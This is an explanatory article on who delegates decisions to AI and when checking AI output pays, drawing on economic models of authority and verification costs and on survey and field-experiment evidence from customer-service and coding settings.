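# Who hands decisions to AI, who holds back, and why

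## What it means to delegate a decision to AI

Delegating a decision to AI means letting an AI system make a decision or do a task that a person would otherwise handle. A lender delegates when software approves a loan that an officer used to approve, and a programmer delegates when an AI agent writes and runs the code. People can use an AI tool without delegating to it, and those with identical tools differ widely in how much they hand over and how closely they check the results.

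### One complaint, handled four ways

A customer writes to an online shop to say that a lamp arrived broken. The shop must decide whether to refund the money, send another lamp, or refuse. In the oldest arrangement, a human service agent reads the message, looks up the order, decides, and writes the reply.

An AI assistant can leave most of a decision to the person using it. In customer service, for example, the software drafts a reply or proposes a refund, and the agent accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in which Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, gave its customer-service agents suggestions of this kind. *Adoption* means using an AI tool at all, so an agent who rewrites most drafts has adopted the tool just as much as one who sends them all unedited. The second agent has a higher *adherence rate*, which is the share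 of an AI system's suggestions that a person follows. An *override* is a person's decision to depart from what the system recommended.

*Delegation* begins when the system settles the refund and writes the reply, and the agent only looks over the result. According to *Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a guide to ways of working with AI, the person gains time for higher-level tasks but loses touch with the output. The guide recommends checking selectively and taking the work back when a result looks wrong. *Unverified delegation* is delegation in which nobody checks the output well enough to catch a mistake. This can happen even when someone approves the output. For example, if the system has refunded the wrong order, an agent who skims the reply for tone and clicks "approve" will not find out.

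Finally, a chatbot can read the complaint, issue the refund and close the case with no person involved. A manager might still check a sample of closed cases and reverse the bad decisions, but whether that helps depends on timing. The manager can correct a mistaken refusal the same afternoon, but perhaps not after the customer has gone elsewhere. *Human control* is therefore a person's practical ability to notice a wrong AI decision and change it in time.

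### The right to decide and control over the decision

An agent who must approve every refund formally has the final say but may not control the decision in practice. The economics paper *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines *formal authority* as the right to decide and *real authority* as effective control over decisions, and models how someone can have one without the other.

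In the model a principal holds the right to decide and a subordinate proposes. The principal learns the facts of a case with probability E, at a cost in effort that rises with E; the subordinate learns them with probability e. An informed principal picks the option she likes best, worth B to her. An uninformed principal accepts an informed subordinate's proposal, because choosing blind risks something worse, and receives αB on average, where α (above 0 and at most 1) measures how well the subordinate's preferred option suits her. Her expected payoff is

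EB + (1 − E)eαB − (cost of learning),

and the subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − E)e. A principal with too many cases has a low E. She keeps the right to decide and loses control.

Suppose an AI system takes the subordinate's place and proposes an answer to every complaint. Two supervisors each receive 1,000 proposals, and each always spots a wrong one when they read the case properly. The first supervisor reads all 1,000 and overrides the 20 that are wrong. The second has a worse system, with 200 wrong proposals spread evenly among the 1,000. He has time to read only 100, so he finds and overrides 20 and approves the rest unread, sending 180 wrong answers to customers. Both supervisors have adopted AI, and both have an adherence rate of 98% because they overrode 20 proposals each, but only the first has control.

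The second supervisor follows 98% of the advice of a system that is right 80% of the time. This is *over-reliance*, which means following AI advice more than its accuracy justifies. *Under-reliance* means following it less than its accuracy justifies. Following 80% of the advice would not by itself fix the problem, because a supervisor who rejected a random fifth of the 1,000 proposals would still approve about 160 of the 200 wrong ones and reject about 160 of the 800 good ones.

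*Calibration* is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. For example, a well-calibrated person who is 90% sure of each answer in a set gets about nine in ten of them right.

Aghion and Tirole wrote about people, and part of their theory does not apply to AI. In their theory, subordinates work harder when they have more say. Software has no such motive, but the person working alongside it does. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans modelled an employer who can give a decision to a person or an AI. The AI's choices may suit the employer better, but the employer also needs the person to put effort into learning the facts. An employer who wants that effort is more likely to leave the decision with the person, and to spend less on making the AI reliable.

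### Counting users

Most figures on AI at work come from surveys, and most surveys measure adoption. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses a recurring online survey of about 5,000 American adults per wave, weighted to match the working-age population. In May 2026, 45% of workers said yes when asked "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The figure was 33% in August 2024, when the quarterly series starts (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*).

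Estimates of AI use vary with the question asked. A Gallup poll found that 52% of US employees used AI in their role in the second quarter of 2026, but only 30% used it a few times a week or more and 15% daily (Kemp, *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*). Adoption is much lower when measured by firm. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) put it at about 18% of firms and about 41% of workers in late 2025. The share of work hours is lower still, at 6.3% for generative AI in May 2026, according to the same tracker that gives the 45% figure (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work*).

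AI use varies widely by occupation. Bick and colleagues compared actual use with the use predicted from "exposure scores", which rate how much a language model could speed up a job's tasks.

| Occupation | Workers using generative AI | Predicted from exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | 87.3% | 55.1% |
| Chief executives | 79.7% | 52.4% |
| Special education teachers | 70.9% | 38.6% |
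| Customer service representatives | 30.1% | 61.0% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 16.8% | 61.0% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% | 54.0% |
| Animal caretakers | 5.3% | 30.6% |

Occupations that use generative AI more than predicted tend to give workers a good deal of autonomy. The researchers suggest that compliance rules, confidential data, standardised workflows and weak incentives limit its use in clerical jobs, though they did not test these reasons. They call adoption "widespread but shallow". More than a fifth of workers use generative AI in over 80% of occupations, but the share exceeds 70% in only about one in six occupations and for no single task.

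Workers doing the same task differ a great deal in whether they use AI for it. The task accounts for about 11% of the variation in use. Adding age, sex, race and education raises that to 13%, even though other studies find gaps in uptake by income and gender. Adding an indicator for each individual raises it to 44%, which means that some people use AI across most of their work while their colleagues do not.

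None of this shows who has given up control. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) describes a worker's behaviour with two numbers: d, the probability of delegating a task, and s, the effort spent checking the result. If the AI is right with probability p and checking catches an error with probability φ(s), then the worker delegates the task and misses an AI error with probability d(1 − p)(1 − φ(s)). A worker who answers yes to the survey question may only be reading suggestions, so d could still be zero, and the answer gives no information about s.

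The survey also misses some delegation. Bick and colleagues treat their estimates as a lower bound because respondents may not notice AI built into other software. The lamp complaint suggests a larger gap. If a chatbot settles the complaint alone, no worker has used AI for it. An employer could delegate half its incoming complaints this way, and a service representative who never uses the chatbot would still truthfully answer no to the survey. The 30% figure for customer service representatives is therefore a poor guide to how many complaints are delegated to AI.

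### Logs, ratings and planted errors

Usage logs don't rely on users' memory, since the provider records every conversation, but they leave out people who don't use AI. A task's share of all chats also combines several quantities. In Bick and colleagues' notation it is ωan/C, where ω is how common the task is in the economy, a the share of workers who use AI for it, n the number of chats each instance takes and C the total number of chats. A task can therefore make up a large share of chats because it takes many attempts. Classifying chats by task is another problem, since over 15% of chats in OpenAI's data fall under editing written material, which the official classification assigns to the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. Chat logs also usually end at the answer, so they don't show whether the user read it, tested it or pasted it straight into a letter to a customer.

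Firms that build AI into their own systems can log more, including each accepted suggestion and each override. But as the two supervisors above show, a low override rate can result from either a good system under close supervision or a poor one under almost none. To tell these cases apart, someone has to determine separately which proposals were wrong.

Workers' opinions of AI also don't show whether they check its output. In the Alibaba experiment, 77% of responding agents agreed that the suggestions made them faster and 64% that the suggestions were good, but an agent can hold both opinions whether or not she reads the drafts. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that Gallup's frequent AI users spend less time searching and writing, but mostly say their mental effort hasn't changed since they began using AI. Checking may have taken up the effort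 that writing used to require, but the answers are equally consistent with less checking and harder work elsewhere.

The most direct method is to plant errors and count how many of them people catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it violated a requirement but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants that those checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly the same whether or not they had fixed the defect.

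The experiment also tested the other measures. Participants with more experience of AI agents did no better or worse at catching defects, although a sample of 36 could easily miss a moderate difference. Typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish successful attempts from failed ones, but time spent did. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. In the successful cases, a larger share of the time passed without any typing, presumably because participants were reading. A manager who treated a lack of typing as idleness would therefore have misjudged the people who were checking the work. Self-reports were also somewhat informative, as people were more likely to have found the error when they rated themselves more thorough than usual.

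A weakness of planting errors is that the catch rate depends on the errors chosen. It ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall 39% is not a general estimate of how well programmers supervise AI. Laboratory participants also don't have the customers, backlog or risk of losing their job that programmers have at work.

### Three explanations and their predictions

One reason some people and firms may delegate more than others is that they are worse at the job. Someone who does a job badly gains more from passing it to a capable system, so within a team that shares the same tools and workload, the least skilled should delegate first. But skill at the job is different from skill at checking. In Huang and colleagues' model, the choice to check depends on how much effort checking takes and how much harm an error does, and a tiny difference in checking ability can move a worker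 from checked to unchecked delegation. The model therefore predicts that unchecked delegation will appear first among weak checkers, who may be good at the work itself.

If people delegate because they have too many cases and too little time, the same person should delegate more and check less on a busy day than on a quiet one, and this should be true of skilled people too. Aghion and Tirole's overloaded principal delegates for this reason alone, approving proposals unread because she cannot learn enough about each one.

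When competition drives adoption, the firm makes the decision rather than the individual agent. Under *strategic complementarity*, a firm has more reason to adopt when its rivals do. A shop whose competitors answer complaints in seconds may feel it has to do the same, whatever its managers think of the chatbot. Adoption should then follow that of rivals and cluster within industries, and the individual agent's skill or workload should matter little. Competition might explain why a firm buys the tool, but not what its staff do with it. In a study of 100,000 engineers at 500 firms, reviewed by Imas in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, only about half had begun using AI coding tools 18 months after their employers adopted them.

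The three causes are hard to separate. A slow worker has a longer queue, and a firm under pressure from rivals may cut staff and so overload those who remain. The large differences between individuals in Bick and colleagues' data fit any of the three, because an indicator for each person captures skill, usual workload and employer together. The differences could also reflect learning. Workers who had already used generative AI six months earlier applied it to about 0.4 more tasks than newer users, though early users may have been keener to begin with. Separating these explanations requires evidence in which only one cause changes, such as data on the same worker on busy and quiet days, or on similar firms whose rivals adopted AI at different times.

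## When it pays a person to delegate, and when to check

Someone who knows exactly how often an AI system is wrong may still have good reason not to check it. In a simple cost model, weak checking skill, a heavy workload or a small personal stake in the result can each lead to that choice.

### The checking rule

A service agent settling a complaint can do the work herself, delegate it to the AI and send the result unread, or delegate it and check the result. Let w be the value of a minute of her time, v the minutes a check takes, e the AI's error rate, r the share of its errors that a check catches, and L the loss to her from an error. L might be time spent correcting the order, or a mark against her at her next review.

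A check costs wv. It prevents an error only if the AI was wrong and the check catches the mistake, which happens with probability re, so it saves her reL on average. Checking beats not checking when

wv < reL.

Suppose a job takes a person 20 minutes by hand, with a 5% chance of error. Delegating it to an AI takes her 2 minutes, with a 10% chance of error. Checking the AI's work takes another 8 minutes and catches 80% of its errors. An error that gets through is as bad for her as losing 200 minutes of an ordinary day (w = 1). On average, the job then uses up 30 minutes by hand (20 plus 5% of 200), 22 if she delegates without checking (2 plus 10% of 200), and 14 if she delegates and checks (10 plus 2% of 200).

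| Case | By hand | Delegated, unchecked | Delegated, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day (w = 1) | 30 | 22 | **14** |
| Busy day (w = 2) | 50 | **24** | **24** |
| Very busy day (w = 3) | 70 | **26** | 34 |
| Ordinary day, weak checker (r = 30%) | 30 | **22** | 24 |
| Ordinary day, a fifth of the loss (L = 40) | 22 | **6** | 10.8 |

On a busy day, a minute is worth more because other customers are waiting. At w = 2, delegating with checking and delegating without it are equally good for her, and at w = 3 she should stop checking, even though her skill and the AI haven't changed.

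This result depends on L staying at 200 while w rises. If she has to fix the mistake later on the same busy day, the minutes she spends fixing it are worth more too. Then w cancels out of the rule and she should keep checking. Overload changes the choice only when the loss arrives in a quieter week or is something other than lost time. Studies of workload have to establish whether people behave this way.

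On an ordinary day, a checker who catches only 30% of errors spends 8 minutes to save 6 minutes of expected loss, so she should not check. An agent who bears only a fifth of the loss should also skip the check, however good she is at it. Skipping it saves her 4.8 minutes per complaint but raises the expected loss to the shop and the customer, who bear the other four-fifths, from 3.2 minutes to 16.

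Higher stakes can also give a weak checker reason not to delegate at all. With r at 30%, unchecked delegation is best until L reaches about 267 minutes, checked delegation is best from there to 500, and manual work is best above 500. Higher stakes never give a good checker in this example a reason to refuse, because checked delegation takes half as long as manual work and lets through fewer errors.

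A more accurate AI can make results worse if people stop checking its answers. Suppose its error rate falls from 10% to 4%. On an ordinary day, the good checker would then lose an average of 10 minutes per complaint without checking and 11.6 with checking, including time lost to errors, so she stops checking. Her average falls from 14 minutes to 10, but customers now receive wrong answers 4% of the time instead of 2%. If each error takes 600 minutes of people's time in total, including 200 of hers, the total time lost per complaint rises from 22 minutes to 26.

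Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They expect the cost of automating work to keep falling with the price of computing, while the cost of verifying it stays tied to human time. Firms then gain by deploying unverified systems because others bear part of the harm. This theoretical prediction depends on verification staying expensive. Using a second AI to check the work could cut v to almost nothing, but Catalini and colleagues warn that it may miss the same errors as the first, which would lower r.

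### How long to check

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) lets the worker choose how long to check, instead of fixing the time at 8 minutes. If the draft contains an error, the worker finds it within V minutes with probability 1 − exp(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find an error. A caught error takes R minutes to repair, and a missed one loses the worker c minutes. Checking then saves time on average only if the AI's error rate is above κ/(c − R). With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, that threshold is about 0.85%.

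Above the threshold, a worwho checks for the best length of time has a final error rate of 0.85%, however often the AI is wrong. If the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, she cuts her checking from about 12 minutes to about 4 and lets through just as many mistakes. In the complaint example, the better AI led to more mistakes because the agent could not shorten her check, so she stopped checking.

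Checking AI work properly takes a good deal of time. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, estimates the time for AI-assisted work by adding the model's running time, an expert's review time and, when the output falls short, the time to do the task by hand. Lijo calculates from those figures that review alone limits the speed-up from GPT-5, a 2025 model, to 3.6 times. Checking therefore takes over a quarter as long as doing the work. Including the time to redo failed tasks lowers the speed-up to between 1.12 and 1.39 times. More accurate models reduce the time spent redoing work, but not the time spent reviewing it.

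A faster check doesn't necessarily catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that listed a task's requirements and the AI agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. In the checking rule, v fell but r did not rise. Halving v to 4 minutes would keep the service agent checking until w reached 4, but checks would still miss a fifth of the errors.

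### The delegation pipeline

Huang and colleagues put the worker's choice of d, the probability of delegating, and s, the effort spent checking, in a more general form. She succeeds alone with probability p_w, at cost C_w, and the AI succeeds with probability p_a, at a cost C_a close to zero. Checking costs C_v(s) and detects a wrong output with probability φ(s), after which she redoes the task herself. Her overall chance of success is

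p(d, s) = (1 − d)p_w + dp_a + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w.

The three terms cover a task done well by hand, a task the AI gets right, and an AI error that she catches and corrects. Success brings her a benefit b_W and failure a loss ℓ_W, so b_W + ℓ_W corresponds to L in the checking rule. The net value of checking, which the researchers call the verification surplus, is

Φ(s) = (1 − p_a)[(b_W + ℓ_W)p_w − C_w]φ(s) − C_v(s).

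This version of the checking rule also accounts for the time it takes to redo a task and the chance that the redo fails. In the complaint example, redoing the work takes 20 minutes and succeeds 95% of the time, so catching an error is worth 170 minutes instead of 200. The net gain from checking is 0.1 × 170 × 0.8 − 8, or 5.6 minutes. Checking is still worthwhile, but the gain is smaller than the 8 minutes in the simple version.

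Workers differ in two abilities. In this model α measures how reliably a worker catches errors and β how efficiently she does the task by hand. Each worker ends up in one of three workflows:

- **Manual work** (d = 0, s = 0) suits efficient workers who check poorly.
- **Pure delegation** (d = 1, s = 0) suits inefficient workers who check poorly.
- **Verified delegation** (d = 1, s > 0) suits workers who check well enough, and the required α depends on β.

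In the model, a worker delegates either everything or nothing, because for any given s the payoff is a straight line in d. A small difference in ability can therefore completely change behaviour. In the researchers' example, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Two workers are equally weak at checking (α = 0.1), but one has β = 0.70 and the other β = 0.74. Manual work takes the first 1.5 units of effort and the second 1.3, while the AI's lower success rate would lose either of them the equivalent of 1.4 units. The first worker, who is less efficient, therefore delegates everything unchecked, and the second delegates nothing.

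The institution has more at stake in delegation than its workers do. Huang and colleagues define a worker's *quality* as the institution's payoff from her choices. In the illustration, the less efficient worker gains 0.1 by delegating, but her quality falls from 7.05 to 4.90, below the pass mark of 6.4. The other worker's quality stays at 7.11.

According to the main theorem on quality, for each level of β, AI raises a worker's quality if their checking skill, α, is high enough. Quality falls for people who delegate with too little checking skill and stays the same for those who keep working by hand. AI can therefore lift a slow worker who checks well above the institution's standard, or drop a fast worker who checks badly below it. The theorem assumes that the institution values success sufficiently more than the worker does, and that better checkers catch more errors after choosing how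 much effort to put into checking.

Better checking skill can lower quality too. If the checking skill of the worker with β = 0.74 improves from α = 0.22 to 0.23, delegating with a check becomes slightly better for her than manual work. When she switches, she catches only about 18% of the AI's errors. Her success rate drops from 75% to about 70%, and her quality from 7.11 to 5.95. A short training course could therefore lower a worker's quality when no training, or much more of it, would have been safer. A more capable AI can also lower quality for some efficient workers with weak checking skills, because they switch from manual work to pure delegation.

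The sharpness of the switches depends on the payoff being linear. When the researchers add a cost that grows with the square of d, some workers delegate part of the time. Mixing easy and hard tasks also blurs the boundaries. Both versions still have areas of lower quality.

The researchers' one exercise with real data is too small to test any of this. They fitted the model to 38 X-ray cases read by one clinician. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with AI help. The AI alone did so in 14 cases. The recorded times were longer with AI help, and the researchers found a time saving only after subtracting an estimate of the time spent using the software. They present the exercise as a guide to fitting the model.

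### The overloaded superior

To show how an overloaded superior loses real authority while keeping formal authority, Aghion and Tirole suppose that she supervises m subordinates and that attention becomes more costly the more of it she has already given. She chooses E, her probability of learning the facts of each case, so that

(1 − αe)B = g′(mE).

As before, e is the subordinate's probability of learning the facts, and α measures how well the subordinate's preferred option suits the boss. The left side is the boss's gain from informing herself. Her best option is worth B, but she would have got αeB on average anyway by accepting the subordinate's proposal. The right side is the added burden of giving the matter a little more attention.

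When a manager has more subordinates, each extra bit of attention takes more effort, so she gives less to each case. E is the probability that she knows the facts of a case, and e is the probability that the subordinate does. If the effort needed for each extra bit of attention rises in proportion to her total attention and e stays fixed, doubling the number of subordinates halves E. Suppose E falls from 60% to 30% and e is 90%. The probability that the subordinate effectively decides, (1 − E)e, then rises from 36% to 63%.

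Urgency has a similar effect to overload. If investigating a project delays its profit, a manager investigates briefly when the opportunity is short-lived, and not at all if she trusts the subordinate enough.

Aghion and Tirole also find that a firm does best when its superiors are somewhat overloaded. An overloaded superior can credibly promise not to interfere, which encourages subordinates to show initiative. AI systems offer no such gain, and without it the same model gives no reason to add another subordinate once the attention it needs is worth more than what it contributes.

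The economist Joshua Gans applied the overload argument to machines in his 2017 slides, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. If a person's judgement gets worse as she monitors more situations, the machine has real authority once she monitors enough of them. In a related paper of the same title, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb conclude that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved them.

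*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that an AI system can also gain real authority by choosing which options a manager sees. If the software lists only a refund or a refusal for the broken lamp, the service agent may check both carefully and never think of sending a replacement. In the checking rule, r would be low for this kind of error however long she spent checking.

### Choosing between a person and an AI

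The checking rule describes a worker deciding what to hand over, but in the model by Athey and colleagues, the employer makes that decision. The AI identifies the employer's best option with a given probability. When the AI decides more often, an employee's effort to learn the facts matters less. She then makes less effort, a danger the researchers describe as falling "asleep at the wheel".

A partly capable AI can therefore leave the employer worse off than no AI. Suppose the employer's best option is worth 100 and the employee's favourite is worth 80 to the employer on average. With the simplest effort cost in the paper, an employee working without AI always learns the facts, and the employer gets 80. If the employer gives the decision to an AI that finds the best option half the time, the employee halves her effort. She then learns the facts in only half of the cases where the AI fails,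 and the employer gets 50 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 80, or 70. The AI has to succeed more than 75% of the time before the employer does better than with no AI.

An employee works harder when she has the final decision, because the AI cannot overrule her. Leaving the decision with her is worthwhile if it raises her effort enough and her preferences are close to the employer's. Once E reaches α (0.8 in this example), the AI should decide no matter how hard she would work.

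The employer's reluctance to pay for a reliable AI looks odd, as does the model's result that an employer may prefer an AI biased towards options the employee dislikes, so that she works harder to avoid depending on it. Both results depend on the employer being able to choose only who has authority and what kind of AI to use. An employer who could also pay for careful checking, or plant errors to test whether the employee checks, would have less reason to choose an unreliable or biased AI. The basic model also assumes that an AI makes no recommendation unless it has found the best option. A chatbot that gives wrong answers in the same tone as right ones is a harder problem, because the employee can't tell when she needs to look for the answer herself.

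### What the models leave out

All these calculations depend on the AI's error rate, which a person may misjudge. If the service agent believes that the AI errs 4% of the time when the true rate is 10%, she stops checking and pays 22 instead of 14. If she believes it errs more than half the time, she does the work by hand and pays 30, so distrust is the worse mistake in this example. Lijo finds the opposite when the AI's true error rate is high enough. Believing the rate to be ten times too low then adds 33.5 minutes per task, while believing it to be ten times too high adds about 7. But Lijo's distrustful worker only checks for longer and never stops using the AI. Which mistake is worse therefore depends on whether a distrustful person checks for longer or refuses to use the AI.

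Lijo also tested mistaken beliefs on an AI reviewer checking briefs that another AI had drafted. When the reviewer was told that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief than when it was told the true rate, and the share of briefs in which it missed a wrong figure rose from zero to 22.5%. The experiment used one AI model with explicit costs in its instructions, so it confirms that the reasoning is consistent but doesn't show how people behave.

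Correcting a belief about the AI's error rate takes more checking than most people would do. In the complaint example, checking is no longer worth the effort on an ordinary day once the error rate falls below 5%. To be 95% confident that the rate is that low, the agent would need to audit about 59 cases in a row thoroughly and find no errors. Once she stops checking, she learns about errors only from complaints.

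The models also leave out habit by treating each task as a fresh choice, whereas a person who has approved a hundred replies may approve the next without thinking about it. Huang and colleagues also hold both abilities fixed, so their workers neither improve at checking with practice nor forget how to do the job by hand.

The loss from a mistake, L, could include damage to reputation, but the models use the same L whether the worker or the AI made the mistake. Clients or courts may judge the two differently. In the complaint example, a good checker would go back to manual work only if the loss from an AI error were five times the loss from one of her own. For the weak checker, a loss about 43% larger would be enough. A penalty aimed at careless use of AI could therefore deter weak checkers from using it while being far too small to deter good ones.

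Many workers don't choose whether to delegate. A manager can require staff to use an AI tool, forbid it, or set a time limit that leaves only one option. Huang and colleagues add a time limit in one version of their model and find that some people who would have worked by hand switch to delegating without checking, because they no longer have time for manual work and aren't good enough at checking for it to be worthwhile. If the shop allows five minutes per complaint, the service agent doesn't have time to do the job by hand or make an 8-minute check, so she will delegate without checking, however good she is at checking and however much of the loss she bears.

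## Whether weaker performers delegate more

If people who do a job slowly or badly gain the most by delegating it, they should delegate first and most. Studies on this measure different things: who starts using AI, who follows its suggestions, and who does better as a result. For example, a struggling service agent might never open the tool, or she might send every draft it writes and serve her customers no better.

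### Who starts using AI

The most detailed data on uptake come from Denmark, where researchers can link workers' survey answers to official records of their earnings, occupation and wealth. For *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) surveyed about 18,000 people between November 2023 and January 2024. The respondents worked in 11 occupations in which ChatGPT could save time, including accounting, teaching, journalism and software development, and 41% of them had used it for work.

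Within an occupation, newcomers used it more. With each extra year of experience, workers were about 1.4 percentage points less likely to have used it, or 0.6 points less likely among workers of similar age, sex, earnings and wealth. Newcomers are on average less skilled than experienced workers, so this fits the idea that weaker performers use it more.

The evidence on earnings points the other way. Among people in the same occupation who were alike in age, experience, sex and wealth, someone who earned twice as much as another in 2022 was about 6 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT. The difference falls to about 3 points among people in the same workplace with similar tasks, so some of it comes from where better-paid people work and what they do there.

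Humlum and Vestergaard interpret the earnings gap as a sign that more able workers are more likely to adopt AI. But pay is a rough measure of ability, and in the same data neither school grades nor years of education were related to use. Better-paid workers may instead have more freedom to choose their tools.

Sex made a bigger difference than pay. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work, and 12 points less likely after also accounting for workplace, tasks, age, experience and earnings. Expected usefulness can't explain this, because men and women gave almost the same estimate of the share of job tasks ChatGPT could do in half the time (38% and 37%). In a study of 595 Norwegian business students that Imas reviews, the gap was widest among the highest-performing women. It disappeared once the researchers accounted for students'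 attitudes, such as the belief that using AI is cheating.

In general, expecting a benefit from AI is a poor predictor of using it. The Danish workers were about twice as likely to think that ChatGPT saves experts less time as to think it saves them more, so they understood that less expert workers had more to gain. Yet only about 23% of those who believed it could halve the time for a task planned to use it within the next two weeks. Telling a randomly chosen group of workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save them did not change their use of it. Workers named employer restrictions and a need for training as the main obstacles.

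A second wave of the survey, from late 2024, covers about 25,000 workers and all AI chatbots. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports that chatbot users whose employers encouraged AI earned about 9% more than comparable non-users whose employers did not. Users without such encouragement earned about 4% more. Both gaps existed in full before chatbots arrived, and two years after ChatGPT's launch the researchers could rule out an average effect of chatbot use on pay larger than 2%. AI has improved a great deal since that wave, so the pattern may have changed.

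Chatbot users in the second wave were also more likely than non-users to have changed occupation since the tools appeared. This suggests a distinction between inexperience and low ability, either of which might be called "weak". A capable person who has just moved into IT support lacks experience, and a chatbot can help make up for that. Nothing in the Danish data suggests that people who had done the same job badly for years rushed to adopt chatbots.

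Employers' support for chatbots mattered far more than any of this. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, supplied a chatbot and offered training, 93% of workers had used one at work, compared with 41% where employers did none of these. That is a gap of 52 points, against 6 points for a doubling of pay. Workers who are keen on chatbots may choose employers who are keen too, but it would take a lot of such sorting to produce a gap that large.

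### Who follows the advice

Even when an employer gives everyone the same AI tool, people differ in how much of its advice they take. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a large software firm that introduced an assistant based on an early GPT model in 2020. The assistant read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

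Agents followed 38% of the suggestions on average, and the middle half of the monthly rates fell between 23% and 50%. The rates varied about as much within teams and offices as overall, so a few enthusiastic managers cannot explain the variation.

Weak and strong agents followed the AI assistant's suggestions at similar rates. The researchers had ranked the agents' skill before the assistant arrived, using their speed, the share of problems they solved and their customers' satisfaction. At first, agents with more than a year in the job followed 30% of suggestions, while those with less than three months followed 37%. Adherence then rose in all groups, fastest among the most experienced agents, and the difference was gone after five months.

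The equal rates across skill groups may partly reflect how the firm counted. It counted an agent as following a suggestion if she copied it or typed something very similar herself. The assistant was trained on past chats, and its suggestions seem to have passed on the habits of the best agents. A strong agent could therefore have been counted as following suggestions she never looked at. If that happened often, weaker agents relied on the assistant more, compared with strong agents, than the figures show.

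Weaker agents gained more from the assistant. Agents solved 15% more problems per hour on average, but the least skilled fifth solved 36% more and the most skilled fifth did not speed up at all. The most skilled agents also solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Managers decided who got the assistant first, which could distort these comparisons, but a small randomised pilot found a similar average gain.

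The best agents' adherence rose as fast as everyone else's, though they might have been expected to lose interest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these agents may have stopped taking the time to write an excellent reply when an adequate one was ready to send. This is consistent with the checking rule, since a slightly worse reply may have almost no consequences for the agent. If this is over-reliance, it is clearest in the study among the strongest performers.

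People who follow an AI's advice may also still be learning the job. The fifth of agents who followed the most suggestions in their first month became close to 25% more productive, compared with about 10% for the fifth who followed the fewest. Those who followed the most may have had the most to gain. But during outages of the assistant, agents who had followed it closely still handled chats faster than they had before it arrived, while those who had mostly ignored it did not. This suggests that people learned something from the replies they sent, though outages were rare and the estimates are noisy.

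### Having the tool and using it

The Alibaba experiment in *Generative AI in Action* found a much clearer difference by performance. It ran for four weeks in early 2024 and covered 5,940 agents, all with less than a year in the job. Alibaba randomly gave about half of them the assistant. Among agents who had it, the lowest-rated fifth used a suggestion in 39.3% of their chats, compared with 18.3% for the highest-rated fifth. The ratings came from customers in the four weeks before the experiment.

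At Alibaba, then, the weaker performers followed suggestions twice as much as the stronger ones. Alibaba counted only suggestions that an agent sent with one click or copied and then edited, so a strong agent who typed a similar reply on their own did not count as a user. That may explain part of the difference from the software firm's results. The Alibaba agents were also all fairly new, and the experiment ended after a month, whereas adherence at the software firm took five months to converge.

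About 18% of agents with the assistant never used it, and about 6% used it in every chat. Because so many agents never used it, giving them the assistant has a much smaller average effect than using it does, and the researchers estimate the two effects separately.

The effect of access comes from comparing all the agents who had the assistant with all those who did not, whether or not they used it. Access raised the average customer rating by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. But it had raised use by only about 23 percentage points. If suggestions that nobody uses have no effect, that 23-point rise in use must have produced the whole change, and the effect of going from no use to use in every chat is

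0.042 / 0.228 ≈ 0.184 points.

Comparing users with non-users would give the wrong answer, because weaker agents used the assistant more and had lower ratings to begin with. Random assignment avoids this problem. To test the assumption about unused suggestions, the researchers looked at agents who had the assistant but never used it, and found no significant change in their main results.

| | Lowest-rated fifth | Highest-rated fifth |
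|---|---|---|
| Share of chats with a suggestion used | 39.3% | 18.3% |
| Effect of access on customer rating | +0.81 | −0.28 |
| Estimated effect of use in every chat | +2.14 | −1.51 |
| Effect of access on time to identify the problem | −6.4% | −3.9% |
| Effect of access on repeat contacts within three days | no clear change | +0.9 points |

The best agents were therefore right to use the assistant less. If each use lowers an agent's rating by the same amount, the best agents would have lost about 0.6 rating points instead of 0.28 had they used it as often as the lowest-rated agents did.

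The researchers think the best agents got worse because the assistant disrupted the way they worked. Agents at Alibaba handle several chats at once, and the assistant speeds up the opening of each one. The researchers estimate that full use of it slowed top agents' replies by 9% and increased the time they spent away in other customers' chats by 27%, though the evidence for the second figure is weak. More of these agents' customers also came back with the same problem within ten minutes. Bad advice does not seem to be the cause, since the assistant's diagnosis of the customer's problem matched the agent's final record about as often for the best agents as for the weakest.

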